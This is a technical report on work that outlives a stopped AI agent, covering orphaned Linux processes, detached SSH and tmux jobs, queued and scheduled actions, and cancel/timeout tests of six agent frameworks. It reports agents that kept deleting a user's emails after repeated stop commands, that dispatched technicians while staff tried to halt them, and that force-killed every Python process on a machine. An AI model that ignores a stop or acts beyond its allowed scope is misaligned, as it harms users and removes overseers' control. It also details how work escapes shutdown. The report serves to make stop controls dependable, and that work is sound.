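# Work left behind by a stopped AI agent: accepted API requests, detached remote processes and outbound callbacks

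## What an agent sets in motion, and what stopping it reaches

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and calling online services. Much of what an agent does is start other tasks, as when it launches a program on a second computer, places an order with a cloud company or schedules a job for that night. Some of these tasks continue after someone stops the agent, because they run elsewhere or are set to start later. Any script can produce such *leftover work*, but agents make it harder to track because a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the commands, often without anyone reading each one.

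Whoever has to confirm that an agent's activity is over usually starts with a message on the screen and a list of running programs. Both can be accurate and still leave out most of the work the agent started.

### Agent, harness, tool call, parent process

A language model by itself only writes text. To act, it needs a program that sends it a prompt, extracts any requested action from the reply, performs the action, returns the result to the model and repeats. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program by its common name, the *harness*. The agent is the model and the harness together. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as a model plus everything around it that lets it act. A *run* is the agent's work on one task, from its start until it ends or somebody stops it.

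Within a run, the model acts through *tool calls*. A tool call is model output that requests an action, such as running a command or sending an email, in a form the harness can process. The output alone does not perform the action. Perez (2026) stresses in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, that the email leaves only when the program with access to the mail account carries out the request. A stop can therefore act on that program, which is conventional software, whatever the model writes. But once the harness has passed a request on, stopping the model has no effect on that request.

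An operating system runs every program as a *process*, and one process can start another. The harness runs as one process, and when the model requests a command, the harness normally starts that command as a new process. The harness is then the *parent process* and the command is its *child*. Users can display the full tree of processes, and an obvious way to check whether the agent is still running is to look for it there.

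### How far Stop, a kill and a shutdown reach

Pressing Stop sends the harness a *cancellation*, a request to end work that the recipient may act on, ignore or receive too late. How much the harness then ends depends on its design and on how the user leaves it. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI's *Codex App Server* lists one command that interrupts the agent's current turn and another that stops programs still running in the background. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the Esc key interrupts the turn, and exiting the program also ends background commands, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. On macOS and Linux, that includes commands that have detached themselves from the shell that launched them. If the user sends the session to the background instead of exiting, the background commands keep running.

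Sometimes a stop request has no effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how an alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept deleting emails until she got to her computer and ended the process there. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Remote tools may also be allowed to ignore a cancellation. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the recipient "is not obligated to actually stop the work", as *Airlock* (2026) notes in a comparison of agent frameworks.

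A forced kill bypasses the harness. At the operator's request, the operating system ends the process whether or not the program cooperates, but the process's children may keep running. When Joshi killed the engine of Crewroom, the author's own harness, in the middle of a command, the command ended too in all three runs. Some other harnesses left the command running after a crash. Oddly, when Crewroom received an ordinary stop signal from the keyboard instead, the command kept running.

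Shutting down a machine ends every process on it but none on other machines. Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the electricity supply. None of them halts everything. Even a power cut stops only the equipment on that supply, and it may damage the logs a reviewer would need to reconstruct events. Perez describes what is beyond the reach of all six: "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." Cutting the power is therefore a doubtful first move for a reviewer, because it can destroy evidence about work on other machines without stopping that work.

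### Side effects, commit points, leftover work, late effects

A *side effect* is a change outside the agent's memory. An agent causes one when it saves a corrected copy of a spreadsheet, but not when it only reads the spreadsheet.

Every side effect has a *commit point*, the moment after which it goes ahead whatever the agent or its harness does. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which measured the stop functions of six agent frameworks, gives email as an example. The harness can drop a message until it is handed over for delivery, but after that the message arrives even if the harness no longer exists. For a card payment, the commit point is the request that captures the money. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) looks from the provider's side and places the same moment at the last permission check, after which only delivery or settlement remains.

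The distinction determines what counts as happening after a stop. Suppose the operator stops an agent at 14:00. An email that the mail server accepted at 13:59 and delivered at 14:02 committed before the stop. If the email instead sat in an outbox until 14:02 and then went to the mail server, it committed after the stop, and somebody could have deleted it before it was sent.

*Leftover work* is anything a run started that can still cause side effects after the operator has stopped the run. An everyday case comes from the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In *Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled*, a bug report from September 2025, a user asked the agent to run a command that waits for 300 seconds, pressed Stop, and looked at the process tree. The command was still running, but its parent process was now the operating system's service manager instead of Cursor.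 That command was harmless, but the user pointed out that a cancelled software build would keep running alongside the next build in the same project. The user saw the fault again in a later version and complained of having to track down stray programs by hand after every cancelled command.

Besides programs, an agent can leave behind work it has delegated to another agent, actions it has scheduled, and saved instructions or changed settings that other programs use after the run ends (Lu, 2026, *Safe AI Evaluation*).

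A *late effect* is a side effect that commits after the operator has been told that the agent has stopped. Joshi measured one in Crewroom's one-shot mode, which carries out a single task and then exits, by pressing Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion". But the command kept running and completed its side effect, and the harness exited about 30 seconds after the keystroke with the code that conventionally signals success. This happened in all three trials. Here the process list was more reliable than the harness's report, because the harness stayed alive until the command was done. In the Cursor case, a reviewer who looked only beneath Cursor in the process tree would have found nothing.

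Leftover work may or may not produce a late effect, and a reviewer who finds the work in time can still prevent the effect until it commits. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, an Australian telecommunications firm's incident-management bot kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it, and stopping the bot did not call back the technicians already on the road.

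### "The process has ended, so the work has ended"

Most mistaken all-clears come from inferring that an agent's work is over because its process is gone. This inference rests on four premises.

1. *All the work runs in programs that the process started.* Some of it may run on other people's machines, under programs that were there before the agent.
2. *Those programs end when the process ends.* A child process can outlive its parent, as the 300-second command did.
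3. *Nothing that accepted an instruction earlier will act on it later.* A service, a queue or a timer may hold an instruction that reached it before the stop.
4. *Nothing else holds permission to act.* Another program may have its own account, or a copy of the agent's password or key.

If all four are true, the reviewer can conclude from the missing process that the work has ended. They often are true for a small task. For example, an agent that edits three files on a laptop and runs a short script leaves little behind. If any of the four is false, the work may still have ended, by luck or because it was short, but the reviewer needs evidence other than the missing process.

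Zhu and Wang construct a case in which better evidence about the agent itself still does not support the inference. Before the shutdown, an agent's work has put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider. The cancellation then returns a success, the operator withdraws the agent's access token, and the local process exits. All three observations are correct, but a worker program on another machine can still pick up the queued message and turn the reservation into a real transaction. "Fully stopped" would have to mean that no further side effect can follow, and none of the three observations covers the queue.

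Lu describes a stranger failure, in which stopping the agent starts the work. Another program may expect a regular signal from the agent and begin some task when the signal stops. The end of the agent's process therefore doesn't prove that no work is running, because it can trigger that task. Lu recommends disabling the task before stopping the agent.

People make this inference partly because of the controls themselves. Khan argues that the names and documentation of functions such as "cancel" and "timeout" lead operators to expect a barrier, meaning that the run has no further effects once they see the stop. Khan turned this expectation into a testable contract, with matching clauses for approval, rejection and resumption, and none of the six frameworks met all of it.

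### An invented example: a retraining run that stops at 14:00

In this invented case, an engineer at a small company has an agent retrain a small model that sorts customer messages. The harness runs on the engineer's workstation. At 14:00 the engineer presses Stop, and the screen shows "stopped". The harness's process exits a few seconds later, but eight things remain.

SSH is a way to log in to another computer and run commands there. A cluster is a group of computers that share out jobs through a program called a scheduler. A dependent job is one that the scheduler holds back until another has finished. A queue stores messages until a worker program collects them. A webhook is a message that one online service sends to another address over HTTP, the protocol of the web, whenever a certain event occurs. A release tag labels one version of the code as ready to publish.

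| What remains | Where it lives | Who runs it | When it next acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local test program | The engineer's workstation | The workstation's operating system | Running now; overwrites a results file at about 14:20 |
| Data-cleaning program, started over SSH | A server in the company's office | The office server's operating system | Running now; uploads the cleaned training data at about 15:30 |
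| Cluster job of 40 training tasks, with a dependent job that copies the best model into live use | The company's cluster | The cluster's scheduler | 12 tasks have finished, 8 are running, 20 start as computers come free; the dependent job starts once all 40 have succeeded |
| Request for a rented server, answered "accepted" | A cloud provider | The provider | Within minutes; the server is ready, and costs money, from about 14:05 |
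| Unprocessed queue message with the instruction to delete the previous model's files | A queue service | A worker program that the company keeps running | When the worker reaches the message, probably within the hour |
| Timer that starts the retraining again with new data | The office server | The office server's timer service | At 02:00, and every night after that |
| Webhook that reports changes to the training data | The settings of an online storage service | The storage service sends the message; a company program receives it and starts an evaluation | At the next change to the data, whenever that comes |
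| Release tag, pushed at 13:58 | The service that hosts the company's code | An automatic build service | Already at work; publishes the new version at about 14:10 |

The items left behind are ordinary. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, another Cursor user describes test programs that an agent started and that kept using processor time after the user closed the editor. Zhu and Wang list things through which an agent's authority can outlast the agent, including child processes, queue records, timers, webhooks and operations at a provider.

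Switching off the workstation would end only the test program, the one item of the eight that is on it. Switching off the office server as well would end the data cleaning and delay the timer until the server is back on. Neither shutdown would affect the other five items. The queue worker and the build service also log in under their own accounts, which the agent never held, and need nothing more from the agent to finish.

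Not all eight are mistakes. The engineer may be glad that the 40 training tasks will finish but alarmed that the dependent job will put the result into live use without anyone looking at it. A reviewer has to decide on each item separately, and one can take effect before another finishes. The old model's files may be deleted within the hour, while its replacement is still in training. At about 15:30 the cleaned data reaches the storage service, which registers a change, and the webhook starts an evaluation that nobody had asked for when the agent was stopped.

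## Programs that outlive the process or connection that started them

Linux records which process started which, but it does not end a child process when its parent dies. Whether a command survives its harness depends on how the harness launched it and which processes received the termination signal. If the command runs on another machine, its survival also depends on the type of connection.

### Killing a parent process on Linux

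An operator ends a process by having the kernel, the core of the operating system, send it a *signal*. SIGTERM is the ordinary request to end, and Ctrl-C sends SIGINT. SIGHUP (for "hang up") is sent when a terminal disconnects. SIGKILL ends the process by force. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)*, all four end the process by default. A program can ignore any of them or run its own code in response, except for SIGKILL, which allows neither.

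A signal can be sent to one process or to a *process group*. A group normally holds the processes of a single command line, so that Ctrl-C ends them together, and a new process starts out in its parent's group. According to the Linux manual page *kill(2)*, a positive number specifies the process with that ID (PID), a number below −1 specifies a group, and −1 specifies every process that the sender may signal except the system's first process. There is no number for a process together with everything it has started.

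Groups belong to *sessions*, usually one for each login or terminal window. A process can leave its group by creating a new session, where it is at first the only member. Launching commands this way lets a harness signal a command's whole group without signalling itself, but a signal to the harness's group then misses the command. Signalling an entire session isn't simple, according to *Morning Coffee*, a blog post on how Unix processes relate to each other.

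Suppose the harness on the engineer's workstation from the retraining example has started two programs. A file indexer runs in the harness's own group, and the test program runs under a shell that the harness launched in a new session.

| Process | PID | Group | Session | Parent before | After SIGKILL to the harness alone | After SIGKILL to the harness's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 4100 | 4100 | 3990 | 3990 | Gone | Gone |
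| File indexer | 4210 | 4100 | 3990 | 4100 | Running, parent 1 | Gone |
| Shell for the tests | 4320 | 4320 | 4320 | 4100 | Running, parent 1 | Running, parent 1 |
| Test program | 4321 | 4320 | 4320 | 4320 | Running, parent 4320 | Running, parent 4320 |

The kernel gives each orphan a new parent, usually process 1, which on most Linux systems is the service manager systemd. The new parent can also be a closer ancestor that has registered to adopt orphans. The test program does not look like an orphan because its parent shell is still alive. After either kill, the parent column no longer links any surviving process to the harness. The group and session numbers stay the same, so a reviewer who recorded them before the kill can still identify the survivors.

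A harness stopped with SIGKILL cannot end its commands, delete its temporary files or write a last log entry. According to Debian's manual page on signals, a process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL. The kernel frees the harness's memory and closes its files and connections. This sometimes ends a child process too: if the child next writes to a pipe that only the harness was reading, the kernel sends it a signal that ends it by default. A child that writes to a file keeps running. SIGTERM gives the harness time to end its commands first, if its developers wrote code for that.

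In experiments, killing a harness sometimes ended the programs it had started and sometimes left them running. When Joshi force-killed Crewroom, the running command also ended. In *MemMux*, Muku (2026) tested dummy agents that each had one child process. Ten seconds after Muku killed only the agents' main processes, every child was still running, and with ten agents the children held 303 MiB of memory. Muku then killed three real Claude Code sessions mid-task, and three processes holding 525 MiB survived. A reviewer therefore can't assume that one harness will behave like another.

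### Commands on another machine

A command that an agent runs over SSH descends from the SSH server on the remote machine, not from the harness, so no signal sent on the engineer's workstation reaches it directly. Killing the harness may not close the connection, because the local SSH client can keep running as an orphan. If the client does end, the effect on the remote command depends on whether the login had a terminal.

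When the connection for an ordinary interactive SSH login drops, the SSH server closes the login's terminal and the remote kernel sends SIGHUP to the login shell. Bash, the most common shell, passes the signal on to its jobs, including those in the background, and exits. Most programs end when they receive the signal. If the user logs out with `exit` instead, Bash by default sends no SIGHUP, so a background job can keep running.

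Agents more often run a single command over SSH, as in `ssh server command`, and SSH doesn't set up a terminal for it unless the user asks for one. When the connection drops, the command receives no SIGHUP. It loses its input and output channels, and usually ends if it tries to write to the output channels. If it writes to a file instead, it runs to completion. The data-cleaning program in the retraining example can keep running this way.

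The server may also take a long time to detect that the connection has gone. When the client process ends, its machine normally closes the connection at once, but when somebody unplugs the network cable, the server gets no message. By default OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, relies on the operating system's own connection checks, which on Linux start only after the connection has been idle for two hours. A reviewer who looks ten minutes after cutting the network may therefore find a command still running that will later end without further action.

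Several common tools keep a program running through a disconnection on purpose.

| Launch method | After the connection drops | What a reviewer has to stop |
|---|---|---|
| In a terminal, in the foreground or background | Usually ends on SIGHUP | Normally nothing, after a check |
| As a single SSH command without a terminal | Continues unless it needs the connection for input or output | The process on the server and its descendants |
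| With `nohup` | Continues, because it ignores SIGHUP | The same; SIGTERM normally still works |
| Inside `tmux` or `screen` | Continues in a terminal that a separate server process holds open | The session inside `tmux` or `screen` |
| As a system service | Continues as a child of the service manager | The service, through the service manager |

The `nohup` command makes a program ignore SIGHUP and sends the program's output to a file if it would otherwise go to the terminal. Other programs started by that program inherit the SIGHUP setting. `nohup` does not affect other signals.

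`tmux` and `screen` are *terminal multiplexers*, which keep terminals open on a machine so that a user can disconnect and come back later. If the connection drops, the user can no longer see the terminal, but the programs in it keep running. Ending the multiplexer's server closes the terminals, and in Muku's tests with one, five or ten agents, this left no processes running. A program that ignores SIGHUP could keep running after its terminal closes.

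A system service is not tied to the login from which someone started it. When an operator stops a service through systemd, systemd by default sends SIGTERM to every process in the service, waits up to 90 seconds, and then sends SIGKILL. Killing the service's process directly may not stop the service, because many service files turn on automatic restarts, which are off by default. Under the common setting "on-failure", systemd treats death by SIGKILL as a failure and starts the service again under a new PID, but it treats death by SIGTERM as a normal end and does not restart the service.

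Systemd can also end a user's leftover programs at logout, including those under `nohup` or `tmux`. Systemd's own default is to end them for every account except the administrator's, but Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora have shipped with the setting switched off. The same `nohup` command can therefore survive a logout on one server and end on another. Per-user services normally stop soon after the user's last session closes, unless an administrator has enabled "lingering" for the account. A reviewer has to check both settings on the machine.

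### When the agent reports a stop and the command runs on

ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation*, a note by the developers of an agent framework, reports a small test. An operator approved the command `sleep 120`, which does nothing for two minutes, and then pressed Stop. The browser promptly showed the tool as interrupted, with an error code, but the shell and its `sleep` child were still running on the machine. The framework had stopped waiting for the result and would have discarded any late output. However, its shell tool was blocked until the command finished and had no way to receive the stop.

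Ending only the shell could have left `sleep` running, so the developers changed the tool to start each shell in a new session and check regularly for a stop request. When it finds one, it sends SIGTERM to the whole process group, then SIGKILL if anything is left. Their test now starts a real child process, notes its PID, triggers the equivalent of Stop and checks that the PID no longer exists. The new shutdown behaviour applies to commands that the framework runs for a remote user, while direct local calls keep the old behaviour.

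Joshi's Ctrl-C test showed the same mismatch in Crewroom, which reported an abort while the command ran to completion. Joshi had put the harness in the foreground process group of a simulated terminal. A terminal delivers Ctrl-C only to that group, so the command may have kept running because it was in a different group. In a separate trial, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C while the model was still writing its reply, and that run ended immediately.

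In a broader check, Joshi also found that in 15 of 88 runs, processes started by tools were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted, so some may have ended a moment later. The figure comes from a single harness under artificial conditions and doesn't show how often this happens in daily use.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested how three coding agents stop a background task, with five runs for each.

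- *Claude Code 2.1.289* reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running with the system's first process as its new parent.
- *Codex CLI 0.160.0* stopped the task correctly by sending Ctrl-C to the terminal session in which it ran.
- *Gemini CLI 0.62.0* could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them, and its task numbers referred to a wrapper shell instead of the command.

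In the Claude Code result, the agent's own task list no longer contains the surviving process, so a reviewer cannot find it there. This does not contradict Anthropic's documentation, which states that exiting the program ends background commands, because stopping one task and exiting are separate operations. After either operation, a reviewer has to check the operating system's process list to know whether the command has ended.

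A Cursor report from May 2026, *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, describes four test processes that had been running for between 19 and more than 25 hours, each using about one full processor core. They had no terminal, and Cursor's terminal panel did not show them. The agent had run them in WSL, which provides Linux inside Windows. Their parent was WSL process 2662, so a search for children of process 1 would have missed them.

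Some of the command lines killed an earlier process and then restarted the tests, which suggests that the agent had been retrying after a hang. A reply in the thread described a known bug in which the wrapper that isolates the agent's commands could hang while starting, and Cursor did not clean up the earlier attempt when the agent tried again. The suggested workaround was an older terminal tool that avoids the leak but also removes the isolation.

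### Ways to end a whole tree

No single signal reaches a process and all its descendants, so developers use several other methods. The documentation for processx, an R package for starting programs, describes most of them and their gaps.

| Method | How it finds the processes | If the harness crashes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to a process group | By group number | Nothing happens until someone sends the signal | Processes that moved to another group or session |
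| Marker in the environment | By a random label that children inherit | Nothing happens until someone runs the search | Processes that started with a cleared environment |
| Parent-death signal (Linux) | The kernel signals the direct child | Works | Grandchildren |
| Supervisor process | From a list of registered PIDs | Works if the supervisor is still running | Processes that nobody registered |
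| Control group (Linux) | By a membership that children inherit | Needs another program to act on the group | Work that a process outside the group carries out |
| Container | By the container's separate set of processes | Needs someone to stop the container, unless the harness is its main process | Programs on the host, in other containers or on other machines |
| Job object (Windows) | By a membership that children normally inherit | Works if the job ends its members on closing | Processes that the job's settings allow to leave |

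Signalling the process group is the usual choice. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that sends SIGTERM to a background task's group, waits five seconds, and sends SIGKILL if the task is still running. The wait gives a program time to finish writing a file. A success code from the system call means only that at least one member of the group received the signal. On Linux, processx gives every program it launches its own session, so if one of those programs launches another through processx, a signal to the first program's group misses the second program.

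processx gets around this with its environment marker. It gives the first process an environment variable with a random name, which every descendant inherits. A later search finds all processes that carry the variable, even orphans. On macOS, security restrictions can make the search fail without an error.

For crashes, Linux offers the parent-death signal, which the kernel sends to a child when its parent ends for any reason. The signal is reliable and uses few resources, but it reaches only the direct child. If the harness starts a shell that starts a build, the shell ends when the harness does, but the build may keep running. The kernel also treats the thread that created the child as the parent, so the signal can arrive too early if a harness launches commands from short-lived threads. The processx supervisor works on every platform. It checks five times a second whether the parent is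 alive and ends the registered processes if it isn't.

On Linux, *control groups* come closest to covering a whole process tree. Every new process starts in its parent's control group and stays there even if it creates a new session or loses its parent. An operator can end all the processes in a group together, and the kernel reports when the group is empty. *ContractWarden* (2026), a design for limiting the damage an agent can do, waits for this signal before removing a task's restrictions. It also notes that an empty group does not prove that a program outside the group has discarded what it received from inside. For example, a service that systemd starts at the agent's request runs in its own group.

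Control groups need administrator rights or advance set-up, and macOS lacks them, so Muku's tool for running several agents at once doesn't use them. It takes a snapshot of the process tree every second and flags any process that has left its agent's tree. It caught all ten escapes that Muku planted, but it would miss a child process that escaped before the first snapshot. When the tool ends an agent, it signals the descendants while the main process is still alive, because the parent links needed to find them disappear once that process exits.

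A container normally has its own process numbering, and when its first process ends, the kernel kills all the others. Docker's stop command sends SIGTERM to that first process and by default follows with SIGKILL after ten seconds. This stops the entire run if all of it is inside the container. Often the harness runs outside and sends commands in, so killing the harness leaves the container and its programs running. An agent that can control Docker can also start other containers, which keep running after its own stops.

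On Windows, a *job object* can end all the processes in it when the last program holding it open exits, even if that program crashes. processx uses this feature but chooses a setting that keeps those processes' children out of the job, so the children can survive. A reviewer therefore needs to know which job object settings a harness uses. Job objects also don't cover programs inside WSL 2, which run in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel.

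People who don't know the process numbers often kill processes by name. The command `pkill -f` signals every process whose command line matches a pattern. The reply in the Cursor thread recommended it for the stray tests, although it would also end any tests the developer was running.

Agents have killed their own processes this way. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code ended its own session in 2 of 27 trials. The agent's command line contained its prompt, so the kill pattern matched the agent too. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on research tasks, describes an agent that force-killed every Python process on the system, including its own, to start fresh after confusing results. A run that ends like this has not shut down cleanly, and a reviewer should expect some of the programs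 that did not match to still be running.

### Should background programs end with the agent?

*Terminal leaks runninng processes when canceled* argues that Cursor's Stop should forcibly kill everything and that each command should have its own control group. The Cursor user with the 25-hour tests expects an agent's commands to end when the window closes, as they do in a normal terminal, but would accept a panel for finding and killing background processes as a minimum.

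There is also a technical argument for ending every process. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that saves memory by shutting down an idle agent's isolated environment and rebuilding it later. This is safe only if the last command and all its descendant processes have ended, so the system keeps the environment in memory if the agent needs a background server.

However, running long commands is often the reason for using an agent. *Sema Code* (2026) hands commands that exceed a time limit to a background manager, because killing them would throw away partial output. *Prime Agent* (2026) runs each agent session under a permanent background program, so that the session continues when the user disconnects. In all six full-pipeline trials in the study by Horstmann and colleagues, Claude Code worked on other parts of the task while a long script ran in the background. Killing a program can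 also do damage, for instance if it is in the middle of changing a database.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different events alike. A lost connection or an expired time limit is weak evidence of whether the user still wants the work, and keeping it is often right. Pressing Stop is much stronger evidence that the user does not want it. The systems that keep work running also list it and provide a way to end each item, whereas the Cursor users had stray processes that the editor did not show. It seems best for Stop to end everything the run started, after a short grace period, except programs that the user has chosen to keep and can see in a list. Joshi adds that a stop should end the current turn's processes but not background work from earlier turns. That is sensible when the user wants to redirect the agent, but a user who is shutting down the whole run needs the list to include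 the earlier work too.

### What a reviewer lists on each host

The reviewer first needs to know which machines the agent used. The harness's command log shows where the agent logged in, and each of those machines may have connections to others. On every Linux host, the reviewer should make the lists below before killing any process, because killing a process can erase the link between it and the processes it started.

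| What to list | A command that shows it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| All processes | `ps -eo pid,ppid,pgid,sid,user,tty,lstart,cgroup,args` | Commands from the agent's log, processes without a terminal, start times that fall within the run |
| Multiplexer sessions | `tmux ls` and `screen -ls`, for each account the agent could use | Programs in terminals to which nobody is connected |
| Services | `systemctl list-units --type=service`, then again with `--user` for each account | Services that began during the run, and their restart settings |
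| Containers | `docker ps -a` | Containers that the agent started, and their restart settings |
| Network connections | `ss -tnp`, as administrator | SSH connections that lead to further machines |

`tmux ls` shows only the sessions of one `tmux` server, so the reviewer should also search the process list for other servers. The reviewer should list containers from the host, because a process list taken inside a container normally omits processes outside it.

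A PID alone does not identify a process for long, because Linux reuses the numbers. In its process-handling tests, *AuthorityLens* (2026) has the agent read a process's PID, parent, user and command. It also checks the process's identity so that a new process with a reused PID is not mistaken for the original. The start time helps with this too. If PID 4321 has a later start time than in the first list, the test program has ended and another process has taken its number.

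After the stop, the reviewer makes the same lists again and compares them. A quicker way to check a single process is to send it signal 0, which has no effect on the process but reports whether its PID exists. A permission error means the process exists and belongs to another account. A process that has ended can still appear to exist until its parent collects its exit code, and `ps` marks it as "defunct". New processes in the second list also need an explanation, since a service may have restarted or a surviving script may have moved on to its next command. A timer or cluster job that has not started yet has no process, so it appears in neither list.

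## What "cancel" and "timeout" do inside agent frameworks

Developers often build an agent with an *agent framework*, a code library that supplies most of the harness, including functions for cancelling a run or limiting how long it takes. The agent's tools are often functions that run inside the harness's process, so a process list does not show them separately. The operating-system signals that end a stray command cannot end one of these functions without ending the whole harness. Whether the framework's "cancel" ends the function depends on the programming language and how the developer wrote the tool.

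### Three events behind one label

When a user cancels a run, the screen usually changes once, from "running" to "cancelled". That change can hide three separate events: the user requests the stop, the framework tells the *caller* (the program or person that started the run) that the run has stopped, and the tool's side effect either happens or doesn't.

Suppose an agent's refund tool spends ten seconds checking an order and then sends the payment. The user cancels after three seconds, and the framework reports the cancellation at once. If the tool keeps running, it sends the payment seven seconds after the screen changes to "cancelled". The label means only that the framework has stopped waiting for the tool, but a reader will think the refund was cancelled too.

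Discarding late results from cancelled work, as ConnectOnion's framework does, keeps them from interfering with what the agent does next. But the log may then lack evidence of what the cancelled work did, such as a message that a refund went through.

Joshi notes that pressing Stop can leave calls that never started without a result. A reviewer who finds a call with no result therefore cannot tell whether the tool never ran, is still running, or finished without its result being recorded. Joshi's rule for harnesses is that every call the user saw start must later appear as finished, failed or not run.

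### Why a cancelled task can leave a thread running

An agent spends much of its time waiting for a model or a web service to reply. To use that time, Python frameworks rely on *asynchronous* code, in which a single thread (one sequence of instructions) switches between many tasks. Each task runs until it reaches an `await`, a point where it has to wait, and then another task runs. To cancel a task, Python raises a `CancelledError` inside it at one of these points. Unless the task's code catches the error and carries on, the task ends there.

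Many tools are *blocking* functions, which have no such waiting points. On the main thread, a blocking function would hold up every other task until it returned. Frameworks therefore run it on a *worker thread* while an asynchronous task waits for the result. Cancellation ends the waiting task, but the function keeps running on the worker thread until it finishes, so it can still send a refund after the cancellation.

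Python's standard threading library has no function for ending a thread from outside. Forcing a thread to end would be risky because it could leave shared data half-changed or a lock permanently held. Cancellation can still remove a call that has not started because it is waiting for a free worker thread.

A worker thread runs inside the harness's process, so it ends if somebody kills that process, unlike the orphaned commands in the previous section. But on an ordinary exit, Python by default waits for the threads in its standard worker pools to finish, so the refund can still go out while the harness is shutting down.

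In JavaScript, even asynchronous code can keep running after a cancellation. A function that starts slow work returns a *promise*, an object that stands for a future result. The work has usually begun by the time the caller has the promise, and the promise has no method for interrupting it. The usual substitute is an `AbortSignal`, which the caller passes to the function and the function's code can check. JavaScript's built-in function for web requests checks the signal and stops the request, but a tool whose developer ignored the signal runs to the end. Work can also continue after a timeout, because a common way of writing one is to start the work and a timer together and report whichever finishes first, without stopping the work if the timer does.

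### Tests of six frameworks

In July 2026, Khan tested how these mechanisms behave in released software, using the smallest workflow that could show each failure. The workflows ran without a language model, which would only have added random variation. The tools were ordinary functions that each added a line to a log at the commit point instead of sending an email or taking a payment.

Khan defined what counted as a violation before running each test, so every result was a yes or a no. A *cancellation orphan* is a side effect that happens after the caller has learned of the cancellation, and a *timeout zombie* is one that happens after a reported timeout. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

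| Framework and version | Cancel a blocking tool on a worker thread | Cancel a purely asynchronous tool | Let a deadline pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 (Python) | Late effect | Clean | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (llama-index-core 0.14.23) | Late effect | No result | Clean |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Late effect | Clean | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Late effect | Clean | Clean for asynchronous tools; refuses a timeout on a synchronous tool |
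| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Late effect | No result | Reports the timeout only after the side effect has happened |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 (JavaScript) | Does not apply | Late effect | Late effect |

All six frameworks allowed a late effect after cancellation in at least one configuration. LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI SDK stopped an asynchronous tool cleanly, but the same logic ran to completion on a worker thread. A reviewer therefore cannot predict what "cancel" will do from the framework alone. Replacing an asynchronous web library with a blocking one can turn a clean stop into a late effect without changing what the user sees on screen.

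LlamaIndex's own cancel function raises an error inside the workflow but does not affect a worker thread. LangGraph.js acknowledged the abort signal, but the side effect still happened, even though Khan had used the same asynchronous logic that stopped cleanly in Python.

The frameworks differed more on timeouts. The tested versions of LangGraph for Python and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so the tests set a deadline in the surrounding Python code, as an application developer would. In both frameworks, the side effect happened after the reported timeout.

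CrewAI has a built-in time limit, but it kept the caller waiting past the deadline and reported the timeout only after the tool had finished. This doesn't count as a zombie under the strict rule, because nothing happened after the report. But an operator who reads "timed out" and assumes the refund failed may try again and pay the customer twice.

The OpenAI SDK raises an error when a developer tries to attach a timeout to a synchronous tool, which the SDK could not interrupt. This is inconvenient, but it seems better than accepting a limit that the framework cannot enforce, because the developer learns of the problem before the agent runs.

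Khan also tested approval pauses, in which a run waits for a person's consent before a sensitive action. Five of the frameworks offer such a pause before a tool runs, and in all five, another tool in the same step could act during the pause.

The tests show that late effects are possible, but don't measure how often they occur in real deployments. Khan ranks cancellation orphans and timeout zombies as less severe than the approval failures because each normally involves only the one call that was in progress. The harm still depends on the call, since an unwanted payment or deletion may be what the operator was trying to prevent, while an unwanted log entry does little harm.

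### The comparison with Temporal

One possible response is to run the agent on a *durable-execution engine*, which records each completed step so that a workflow can continue after a crash. Khan repeated the tests on Temporal 1.31.2 (server version), a well-known engine of this kind, with automatic retries off so that a second attempt could not be mistaken for a late effect.

In Temporal, an *activity* is a step that does outside work, such as calling a payment service. A long activity can send *heartbeats*, which are short progress messages to the server. According to Temporal's documentation, a running activity can receive a cancellation only through heartbeats. When Khan cancelled a blocking activity that sent no heartbeats, the caller received the cancellation error, but the side effect still happened afterwards. When the same activity sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation and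 caused no side effect.

Heartbeats make a clean stop possible, but a developer has to build them into each activity. Activities also send them only at intervals, so an activity may still commit its side effect between two heartbeats.

Similarly, an activity that ran past its deadline caused its side effect after the caller had received the timeout. Temporal's client software did log that the timed-out activity had completed, so a reviewer can check that log for late completions.

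Khan does not count these results as violations of Temporal's guarantees, since its documentation describes cancellation as cooperative. Temporal did avoid rerunning a completed activity when the test forced a workflow to replay its history.

### Two cancellation reports from users

Khan also collected 13 public bug reports in which a stop function of this kind had failed. They come from the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Eleven concern approvals or resumed runs, and two concern cancellation:

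- *LangGraph:* a subgraph, which is a workflow nested inside another, did not stop when it received `CancelledError`.
- *LlamaIndex:* a workflow handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out.

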